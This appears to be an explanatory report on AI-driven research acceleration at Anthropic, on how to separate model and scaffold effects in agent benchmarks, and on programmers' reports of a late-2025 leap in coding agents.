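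METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance explains about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Lorica adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, so the break and the current rate may have different main causes. If AI assistance had added to those earlier factors, the trend should have kept steepening after October 2025. If the trend has been straight since then, the other factors must have faded as AI's contribution grew. dprkay suspects that it did steepen, with progress about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and about twice as fast only recently. There are too few models, with error bars too large, to tell whether the trend steepened or stayed straight.

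Anthropic's explanation of the first part of the rise also suggests that AI did not cause it. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, and the people involved said in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. Staff also claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic followed up these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified.

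nostalgebraist proposes that Anthropic's late-2025 break was the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Both companies' trends became about twice as steep, and nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. This fits the timing and explains why the industry's record did not speed up twice, to four times the original rate. The two explanations make different predictions. A new training method would probably give a roughly constant faster rate, as it did at OpenAI, whereas increasingly useful AI assistance should steepen the trend further. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning, so it may have been able to test nostalgebraist's explanation in a way that outsiders can't.

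*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should show a similar effect, since its models were not far behind. OpenAI reported steep rises in its researchers' use of AI and in code per contributor, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that compute limits the effect of higher productivity. However, better-chosen experiments could also speed up progress without more of them being run, so the comparison is only weak evidence against METR's estimate.

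### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying these confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR also notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

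Outsiders can test the shape of the published trend, as dprkay did, but they can't check the compute figures behind METR's most confident conclusion about the cause or judge how strong the redacted non-AI explanation is. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A second team would need the access METR had to redo the 80% estimate, and it could reasonably reach a different figure.

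METR depended on Anthropic's records, too. According to Brinsa, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It accepts no payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

### "Less than 2" and "about 2"

In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would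 have been more informative than "less than 2." METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling as a possible warning of much faster progress, not as proof that the danger has arrived.

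METR (2026) had made a related criticism of an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026. It found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The report's staff survey was also weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no."

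METR's later benchmark estimate isn't enough to determine whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, which covers only acceleration due to AI. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the same share, the speedup from AI is 1.2-fold at the low end of METR's overall range and 2.6-fold at the high end. Cotra nevertheless concluded from METR's report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

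## Same model, different scaffold: separating the model from its software

Benchmark series such as METR's compare models, but people use complete agents. Developers often release a new model and a new scaffold version within days of each other. If the success rate then jumps, evaluators cannot tell from the new agent's score which change was responsible. They can test this directly by running the old and new models in both scaffolds on the same tasks, which statisticians call a crossed design.

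### Four scores instead of two

Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 70% after an update that changed both the model and the scaffold. Testers then also run the old model with the new scaffold and the new model with the old scaffold.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 54% |
| New model | 58% | 70% |

The new model adds 8 points in the old scaffold and 16 in the new one. The new scaffold adds 4 points with the old model and 12 with the new one. The interaction, which is the part of the gain that appears only when both change, is 8 points (16 − 8, or equivalently 12 − 4). The full 20-point gain is therefore 8 points from the model alone, 4 from the scaffold alone and 8 from the interaction.

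This makes the model's share of the gain depend on the order of the calculation. Changing the model first credits it with 8 of the 20 points, or 40%, while changing the scaffold first leaves 16 points for the model, or 80%. Both orders are valid, and averaging them gives the model 12 points and the scaffold 8, but this splits the interaction equally by convention rather than on evidence. Publishing all four scores avoids the need to choose a split.

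Interactions are also harder to measure than average effects. With 500 tasks, one run per task and independent scores, the standard error in this example is 2.2 points for the average model effect and 4.4 points for the interaction. Even a measured interaction of 8 points would therefore be weak evidence of a real one.

The size of the interaction also depends on the measure. Suppose the four success rates were 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, which gives no interaction. If every task is equally hard, the chances of succeeding five times out of five are 17%, 33%, 33% and 59%, which gives an interaction of 10 points. An analyst who wants to explain a change in reliability should therefore use pass^k in the four cells from the start.

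### Coding tasks: mostly the model

METR measured most of its time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds calls to the model before each step to propose several actions and rate them. Skeptics thought commercial scaffolds, which developers have tuned for their own models, would do much better.

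METR (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with the same model in Triframe. When METR resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also looked for technical faults that might have held Claude Code and Codex back, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring code had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) barely changed its estimated horizon.

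Time horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals, so these results don't rule out a moderate difference between scaffolds. The test also favored scaffolds built for unattended work. People usually supervise Claude Code and Codex, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that METR's plain scaffolds cause its series to badly understate these models' time horizons.

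A difference between scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same agent. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured both by running seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run unchanged reversed the result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also reversed 13%, while switching the model reversed 26%. Four of the models also attempted 445 easier tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between pairs of scaffolds were within 5 points.

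These figures can be converted into Princeton's measure of consistency. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², therefore equals 1 minus twice the share of tasks on which two runs disagree. If two runs disagree on 13% of tasks, consistency is 0.74. Switching between scaffolds doesn't show whether a scaffold makes an agent more consistent, so testers would have to compare repeated runs within each scaffold.

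Liu and Han found some large scaffold effects, but the direction of the effects varied by model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks. One likely reason is that OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Hitting the limit ended 34 of its runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

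*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in results and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between tasks and between runs. However, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved more than 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a better scaffold to help.

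An analyst studying an update needs to compare successive versions of one product, which differ less from each other than rival products do. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and it came within one task of its results in the current release, where it solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. They also cite Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), who found that 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled. Neither comparison found a step change, though a test of 45 tasks can miss a change of several percentage points.

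Upgrading the model has had much larger effects. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. Liu and Han summarize a more direct comparison from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds running the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Part of that gap arises because larger groups tend to have wider ranges. If scores followed a bell curve, twelve entries would span about 1.4 times as much as five from group size alone. Adjusting for this would reduce the ratio of model variation to scaffold variation from 3.4 to about 2.5.

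### Tasks on which the scaffold matters as much

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scaffolds can matter more than models. Some of its strongest figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). For HAL, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, using more than one scaffold on several of the benchmarks. Two later results form a complete crossed comparison on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

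| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 46% | 12% |

Each model scores 34 points lower in the Generalist scaffold than in SWE-Agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads by 22 points in both, so the scaffold matters more than the model, and the two do not interact. But SWE-Agent is designed for repairing code, while the Generalist is all-purpose. Ordinary product updates rarely change the scaffold this much.

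A grading error caused another large gap on HAL. On the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the Generalist trailed a purpose-built scaffold by 13 points. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that the grader ran only if the conversation ended in a particular way. It had graded 98% of the purpose-built scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded them all, the Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error, which doesn't affect the SWE-bench figures above. Anyone comparing scaffolds should first check what share of each scaffold's runs was graded.

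Small samples can also produce large gaps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's τ-bench score by 26.7 points, a difference of four tasks out of 15.

The evidence from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require browsing and reading files, is stronger. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points across scaffolds. Opus 4.7 had the largest gap on these questions despite being the most capable of the three Anthropic models, contrary to Starace's prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

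That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a different way to use the web, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the control loop alone. The other two scaffolds, which had identical tools, gave Opus 4.7 nearly the same advantage over ReAct. This is consistent with the tools being responsible, although both scaffolds also plan before they act.

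Nadgir and colleagues also ran an old and a new model from one developer in the same three scaffolds on their 39 research-reproduction tasks. This comparison comes closest to the invented example. CORE-Agent is a scaffold designed for this benchmark, and the last column refers to Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

| | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
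| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

Moving from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raises the score by 18 points in CORE-Agent, 3 in Claude Code and 0 in OpenCode. A tester who used only one of these scaffolds could have reported a large jump or none. But only the CORE-Agent comparison uses the same reasoning setting for both models. In OpenCode, Opus 4.5 reasoned before answering and Opus 4.6 didn't, which may have hidden an improvement. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 solved seven tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed, and failed none that Opus 4.5 had solved. If the models were equally good, all seven differences would favor the same model about one time in 64.

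GPT-5.4 had the opposite pattern, with its worst result in the scaffold where Opus 4.6 did best. Judging by the run records, this may be because GPT-5.4 got 56% of its answers in CORE-Agent by looking at a rendered figure, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. It often did this after giving up on running the original code, and such answers were right only about half the time.

Whether scaffolds change the ranking of models depends on the type of task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) used HAL's results to estimate how closely the rankings from two scaffolds would agree, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their estimates run from 0.15 for tasks on live websites to 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, the predecessor of the research tasks in the table. The estimate for web tasks is based on only two scaffolds and has an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. A scaffold can also have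 a large effect on scores without changing the ranking, for example if it lowers every model's score by 20 points. The change in score matters more to an analyst looking at a step in one agent's performance.

Scaffolds also made a bigger difference to coding when models were weaker. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups public submissions to SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025 by model and scaffold. Scores typically spanned 15.6 points for the same model in different scaffolds and 12.0 points for different models in the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. These comparisons aren't controlled, because each team chose its own pairing and put in a different amount of work. Repeated submissions of the same pairing also differed by a median of 5.4 points.

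The claim that most gains come from models holds best for recent models on programming tasks, where a command line is enough to do the work and tests can check the result. Scaffolds matter about as much as models for web research, for tasks that mix files, figures and code, and for weaker models that need help with planning or with managing a limited memory. In those cases the scaffold determines what information reaches the model and which actions it can take.

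### Computing resources can move scores as much as a new scaffold

A crossed comparison is fair only if all four pairs run on equivalent machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test of one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Only the limits on computing resources changed, across six settings. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, even for a moment. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

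Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended level cut the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further increased the success rate by almost 4 percentage points, while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6 points. The extra resources had in effect made the test easier. Agents could now install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, which let them solve tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

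Six points is a large difference in public rankings. Liu and Han cite a terminal benchmark on which the same model scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, a gap of 5.7 points. Dan and colleagues list eleven agents scoring from 87.2% to 99.4%, with at most 2.7 points between neighbors. The effect of extra resources varies by benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, Anthropic found that five times the memory added only 1.54 points, though this is still larger than six of the ten gaps between neighbors in Dan and colleagues' list.

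Anthropic recommends skepticism about differences below 3 points on such leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Its staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they didn't measure this. Testers can guard against both problems by running the four pairs on the same machines and alternating between them throughout the test. If they reuse an archived score for the old agent, a hardware upgrade since then can look like an improvement in the model.

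### When one of the four pairs is missing or unfair

Developers increasingly train models to work in particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), who found that models trained on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Models without that training varied far less. A new model may therefore score below its ability in an old scaffold, and part of its improvement would then appear in the crossed comparison as an effect of the new scaffold or of the interaction between model and scaffold.

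Sometimes a new model doesn't run in the old scaffold. The testers in *Permission Denied* (2026) had settled on a version of Claude Code before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. That version did not recognize the new model, and requests failed before the agent received a usable response. The testers excluded these runs and used a later version for Opus 5. Had they counted the runs as failures, Opus 5 would have scored zero in the old scaffold, and they would have credited the new scaffold with everything the model achieved. Liu and Han ran Opus 5 in an even older release, so testers can sometimes get around such problems.

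Adding a third, simple scaffold such as ReAct or mini-SWE-agent helps show whether a model's gain depends on its developer's own software. The commercial scaffold is still needed, because the product may give users abilities that the simple one doesn't. Epoch AI notes that testing the best available agents requires products like Claude Code, which makes results somewhat harder to reproduce.

Developers eventually withdraw old models, and then nobody outside the company can run the old model in the new scaffold to measure the model's effect there. Testers therefore have to run the mixed pairs while both models are available. An old model may also change before it is withdrawn. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers could supply versions with different degrees of compression under the same name.

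Open-weight models offer a way around this because testers can keep a copy of the weights. They also need to keep the software that runs the model and its numerical precision the same. They can then run the unchanged model as a control in each new version of the scaffold, on the same tasks and machines as the commercial agent.

Suppose a commercial agent gains 15 points after an update to its model and scaffold, and the frozen model gains 3 points when testers move it from the old scaffold to the new one. Those 3 points also include the effects of changes to the test and the machines. If all these changes helped the commercial agent equally, its other 12 points came from the new model. The effects may differ between models, since OpenCode helped one model and hurt another in Liu and Han's tests.

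Two or three control models from different developers would show how much the scaffold's effect varies. Each should solve a middling share of the tasks, because a model that fails or solves nearly all of them has little room to show a change. Controls are most useful for detecting changes in the test or the machines. If the scores of several unchanged models in an unchanged scaffold all jump on the same day, a change in the test or the machines almost certainly caused it, and the commercial agent's score for that day is suspect too.

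## The turning point that programmers reported in late 2025

In the winter of 2025–26, many programmers wrote that coding agents had suddenly become dependable. Their reports are good evidence that agents had improved, but not that the improvement came in a jump. The writers disagreed about the month and the model responsible, and very few had tried an old and a new agent on the same task. Few users run the tests that would separate the effect of a new model from that of new software.

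### What the programmers wrote

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, wrote on January 4, 2026, that the previous November felt like an inflection point. Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as only incrementally better than earlier models, but said the gain had carried them across "an invisible capability line," so that they could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems.

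Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, wrote in a February post that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In October, he had said of agents that "they just don't work," according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He still advised programmers to watch agents closely, because they made subtle conceptual errors.

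*When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?* (Orosz, 2026) describes how Orosz tried agents over the winter break on features he had put off for months. The agents did better than he expected, and he put a few hundred lines of their code into production after reviewing and testing it. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) attributes the turning point to Opus 4.5 in particular, together with Claude Code.

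Some programmers noticed more than one jump. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, describes large improvements in summer 2025 and again in December and January. Its author estimates that agents did 20% of his coding work in August and about 60% after the second improvement.

### Releases, updates and reports in order

The dates below come mainly from a collection of posts by Willison (2026) and from Anthropic's Claude Code change log (2026). Latent Space's *WTF Happened in December 2025?* (2026) dates the release of GPT-5.2 to OpenAI's tenth anniversary, December 11.

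| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| November 12–13 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro |
| November 19 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max becomes the default model in Codex |
| November 24 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 and adds it to Claude Code, with new usage limits and a revised planning mode |
| December 3 | Pro subscriptions begin to include Opus 4.5 in Claude Code |
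| December 6–10 | Claude Code gains agents that work in the background and can alert the main agent |
| December 11 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| December 12 | Claude Code turns on extended reasoning by default for Opus 4.5 |
| December 19 | Last Claude Code release of the year |
| January 4, 2026 | Willison describes an inflection point |
| January 6 | Orosz publishes his article |
| January 7 | Next Claude Code releases |
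| Late February | Karpathy writes that agents "basically work" |

Willison's post of January 4 put GPT-5.2 in November, a month too early. Five days later, LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quoted him giving November and December for the two models. By September he was crediting GPT-5.1 instead (Willison, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, 2026). Orosz named Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, according to a summary of his article in The Pragmatic Engineer (2026). LeadDev also quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who called the step from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 "massive," which doesn't fit the idea that GPT-5.1 had already made the difference.

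Fowler also places GPT-5.2 in November. He quotes Willison's January post, so he probably copied the date from it, and his account can't count as independent evidence for the month. Ivers's *December Awakening* dates Opus 4.6 to January, although it came out in February. When people recall a change weeks later, they can easily misdate it by a month.

Memory can also alter how large a change seems. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Willison (2025) wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that he had used a preview of the model for two days on a large revision of one of his programs. When the preview expired before he had finished, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He called Opus 4.5 excellent, but couldn't identify a meaningful difference in what the two models could do.

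A year later, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), Willison remembered Opus 4.5 as the first model in Claude Code that generally got things right by default. The two accounts are compatible if the remaining work was easy enough for either model, or if the advantage showed only over weeks of use. Willison writes in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that it took a while to become clear how good the agents had become. But of his accounts, only the release-day post compares the two models on the same project, and he noticed no difference there.

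### Four explanations

The reports could have come from a better model, a change to the product, extra time to experiment, or opinions spreading among programmers. More than one of these explanations could be true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Better model | Users notice soon after they get the model, in any scaffold, and lose the gain if they go back |
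| Product change | Users notice after a particular update, in that product only, even if they keep the same model |
| Time to experiment | Reports bunch around the holidays and come mostly from people who had used agents little before |
| Spread of opinion | Reports follow prominent posts and repeat their wording and mistakes, and the difference shrinks in blind tests |

The best reason to suspect a product change comes from Nathan Lambert, who wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* that the jump in Claude Code seemed to come at least weeks after Anthropic had added Opus 4.5. He suspected that a small change to the product had brought large gains, "real (or perceived)." Lambert had already used coding agents for six to nine months, so he wasn't simply discovering what they could do.

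One plausible cause in the change log is that Claude Code began using extended reasoning by default with Opus 4.5 on December 12, eighteen days after the release. Users who had already turned it on should have noticed no change that day, but the others in effect got a different agent with the same model. Claude Code had also added background agents a few days earlier. Ivers credits both the new model and improvements to Claude Code in December.

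Changes to Claude Code can't explain the improvement that people reported in OpenAI's models during the same weeks. In Liu and Han's test, a later Claude model did about as well in a year-old release of Claude Code as in a newer one, which also suggests that updates to the program add little. But their agents repaired bugs without supervision, so the test would not have measured the benefit of a feature that lets a programmer supervise several agents at once. A change log for the program also doesn't cover changes on Anthropic's servers. Rerunning Opus 4.5 with the settings from before and after December 12 would test Lambert's suspicion directly.

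A better model explains why the reports covered two companies' agents. Willison told LeadDev that AI developers had applied reinforcement learning to code, where a program can easily check the answer. But a gain that came only from the model should have been visible from November 24, and most of the enthusiastic reports date from late December or later. Cost may explain some of the delay, since Pro subscriptions did not include Opus 4.5 in Claude Code until December 3 and subscribers had to buy extra usage to run it before then. Opus 4.5 also cost a third as much as the previous Opus model, so some users probably moved up to it from a cheaper model and compared the two.

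The holidays explain the delay in the reports well. Orosz, Fowler and Willison all mention that programmers used the break to try the new agents. Programmers were also building side projects instead of maintaining an employer's code, and Lambert found agents much easier to use on new projects than on existing production code. Willison later admitted that he had become overexcited and quietly retired many of his holiday projects, including a slow, insecure JavaScript interpreter that nobody needed.

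The holidays can't explain all of the reports. Willison (2025) quotes a post by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that was circulating by December 27. Cherny wrote that over the previous thirty days, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 had written all 259 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that he added to his projects. Most of that period came before the break. However, Cherny works on the product, and because he gives no figure for an earlier month, his post is evidence of heavy use but not of a jump.

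Opinions also spread from writer to writer. Fowler quoted Willison, and Latent Space set up a website to collect such reports, though it conceded that its data were sparse and included no time series. Collecting reports this way makes agreement look stronger than it is, because people whose work hadn't changed had less reason to write.

### Programmers who saw little change

One programmer wrote on a discussion forum that the praise for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code seemed completely alien, and reported basically no change since August 2025. They were building a note-taking app from scratch, and had tried both a detailed technical specification and a short description that left the decisions to the agent. Either way, the agent needed constant guidance and manual bug reports. The programmer suspected that enthusiasts were using agents for a narrow range of tasks, while everyone else kept quiet because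 they blamed their own lack of skill.

Lambert's article gives some support to the last point. He expected enthusiasts to tell skeptical friends that they had a "skill issue," and people who expect to hear this are less likely to report a failure.

Another programmer replied that Opus 4.5 was quite a step up in a codebase of a million lines, and gave one of the few comparisons on a fixed task. The programmer had saved the job of converting about 2,000 lines of tests from one framework to another. Opus 4.5 did it with little guidance, in a third of the time Sonnet 4.5 took and for about the same cost, and its first attempt had considerably fewer bugs. The programmer still would not let Opus 4.5 work without close supervision.

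The two largely agreed in the end. An agent can convert existing code more easily than it can design a program from a description, because the old code already specifies what the new code must do. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert's impression that new projects are easier, so "new" and "existing" are probably too crude as categories. A third programmer, who tried Opus 4.5 that December, saw at most a small improvement and thought better prompts might explain it.

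### Benchmarks from the same weeks

Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 77.9%. With 500 tasks, the standard error of each score is about 1.9 points, so these results don't show progress. But on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 54.2% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 58.1%. A gain of 15 points in seven weeks is large, but it is between different companies' models, and OpenAI's model had a new, higher reasoning setting.

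METR's time horizons don't show a jump either. On version 1.1 of its tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.5 was 1.5 times as long as the one for GPT-5, which came out in August. At the growth rates METR had measured on the same tasks, it would normally have been 1.8 to 2.3 times as long, given the time between the two releases. The interval for Opus 4.5 is wide enough to include a jump, but the central estimate is slightly below the trend.

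These benchmarks measure average success, mostly on unattended work, so they could miss an improvement that makes an agent easier to correct without reducing its number of mistakes. Willison told LeadDev that he was most impressed by how long the new models could keep working without getting worse, and that he could now simply ask a model to fix its own errors.

### What commits can show

A commit is a saved set of changes to a program's code, and millions of them are public on the website GitHub. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as a co-author to each commit it makes. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used this line to collect 7.8 million commits by 185,517 people over 13 months.

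Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) counts 180,000 public commits by Claude Code in the week of September 29, 2025, and 2.6 million in the week of March 16, 2026. On average, the number doubled about every six weeks, but two dates aren't enough to tell whether growth was steady or came in a burst in December. Conffab puts Claude Code's share of public commits at 0.7% in September and 4.5% in March, and *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) puts it at 4% in early February. If the two sources counted in the same way, most of the rise in share came before February, which would fit a winter surge.

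Other counts place the growth in coding agent use earlier or later. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that established projects adopted coding agents mainly between March and October 2025, before the reported turning point. In a different set of projects, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that AI-attributed commits rose from 1.6% of all commits, excluding those by bots, in December 2025 to 6.7% by March 2026.

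*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest thing to a monthly series. It covers about 12,800 projects created after August 2025, grouped by age. In early April 2026, files that indicate the use of an agent were present in 44% of the oldest group, which were about six months old. The share was higher in each younger group, at 49%, 53%, 59%, 69% and finally 72% in the newest. The largest increase, from 59% to 69%, was between projects started around January and those started around February, not at the end of 2025.

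Part of this rise comes from how the sample was built. A project needed at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to be included, and a project that reaches that size within weeks is more likely to have had an agent's help.

A change in labeling can also look like a sudden surge in use. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) counts the pull requests that name each Claude model. Those naming Sonnet 4.5 rose from 52 in November 2025 to 1,987 in December, although the model had been available since September. The likely reason is that Claude Code began adding the model's name to commits on December 6.

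Comparing the models within December is more informative, because the new label applied to both. In that month, which Karpathy described as the turning point, the older Sonnet 4.5 still appeared on three times as many labeled pull requests as Opus 4.5 (1,987 to 654). The count for Opus 4.5 then rose to 2,348 in January. Many people evidently switched weeks after the release, which could explain why the reports came late even if the product hadn't changed.

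These figures all measure adoption as well as quality. Commits rise when more people subscribe, when prices fall, or when agents save their work more often. The total also depends on what counts as a commit. GitHub's chief operating officer reported 1 billion commits in 2025, or about 19 million a week (quoted in Willison, 2026), but Conffab counted 27.7 million public commits in one week of that year.

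Merge rates, the share of pull requests that a project's maintainers accept, are a better indicator of quality. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found higher merge rates in the fourth quarter than in the first for Claude, GitHub Copilot and Devin. The study suggests that developers and agents were gradually adapting to each other, so even this measure partly reflects what users had learned.

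A user's own records can conflict with their impressions. Willison, in *datasette code-frequency chart on GitHub*, looked for the effect of coding agents on his main project. The busiest week of late 2025 added 14,638 lines, fewer than were added in one week of early 2018. The largest spike, 37,022 lines, coincided with the models of mid-2026. Lines of code are a crude measure, but November 2025 does not stand out as a turning point in his output.

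### Could small gains have crossed a line?

In Willison's explanation, gradual improvement in the models is enough to produce the turning point, without a sudden jump, once agents become reliable enough to be worth using. For example, suppose a task takes a programmer 60 minutes by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40. If the agent fails, the programmer also has to do the task by hand. With a success rate of p, delegating takes 40 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average, so it saves time only when p is above about 67%. An increase from 60% to 75% turns an average loss of four minutes into an average saving of five.

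The break-even rate can also change. If better tools or more practice reduced the 40 minutes to 30, the rate would fall to 50%, and an agent with a 60% success rate would become worth using even if the model stayed the same. A product change or a holiday spent practising could therefore have the same effect as a better model.

This account fits the benchmarks and explains why people with different work disagreed, but it doesn't explain as well why so many people noticed at once. Programmers have different tasks and spend different amounts of time on checking, so they should reach their break-even points in different months. Each person's use would then jump, but total use would rise smoothly. Many people would report a change within the same few weeks only if they were all close to their break-even points already, or if something else prompted them to report it then. The holidays and a few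 widely read posts could have done that.

Willison has also described the change as a gain in both capability and reliability. In January he wrote that harder problems had become solvable, and in May that agents had gone from "often-work to mostly-work." On release day he asked developers to publish prompts that failed on Sonnet 4.5 and succeeded on Opus 4.5. Such examples would test the claim about capability, but testing the claim about reliability would require running both models many times on ordinary tasks.

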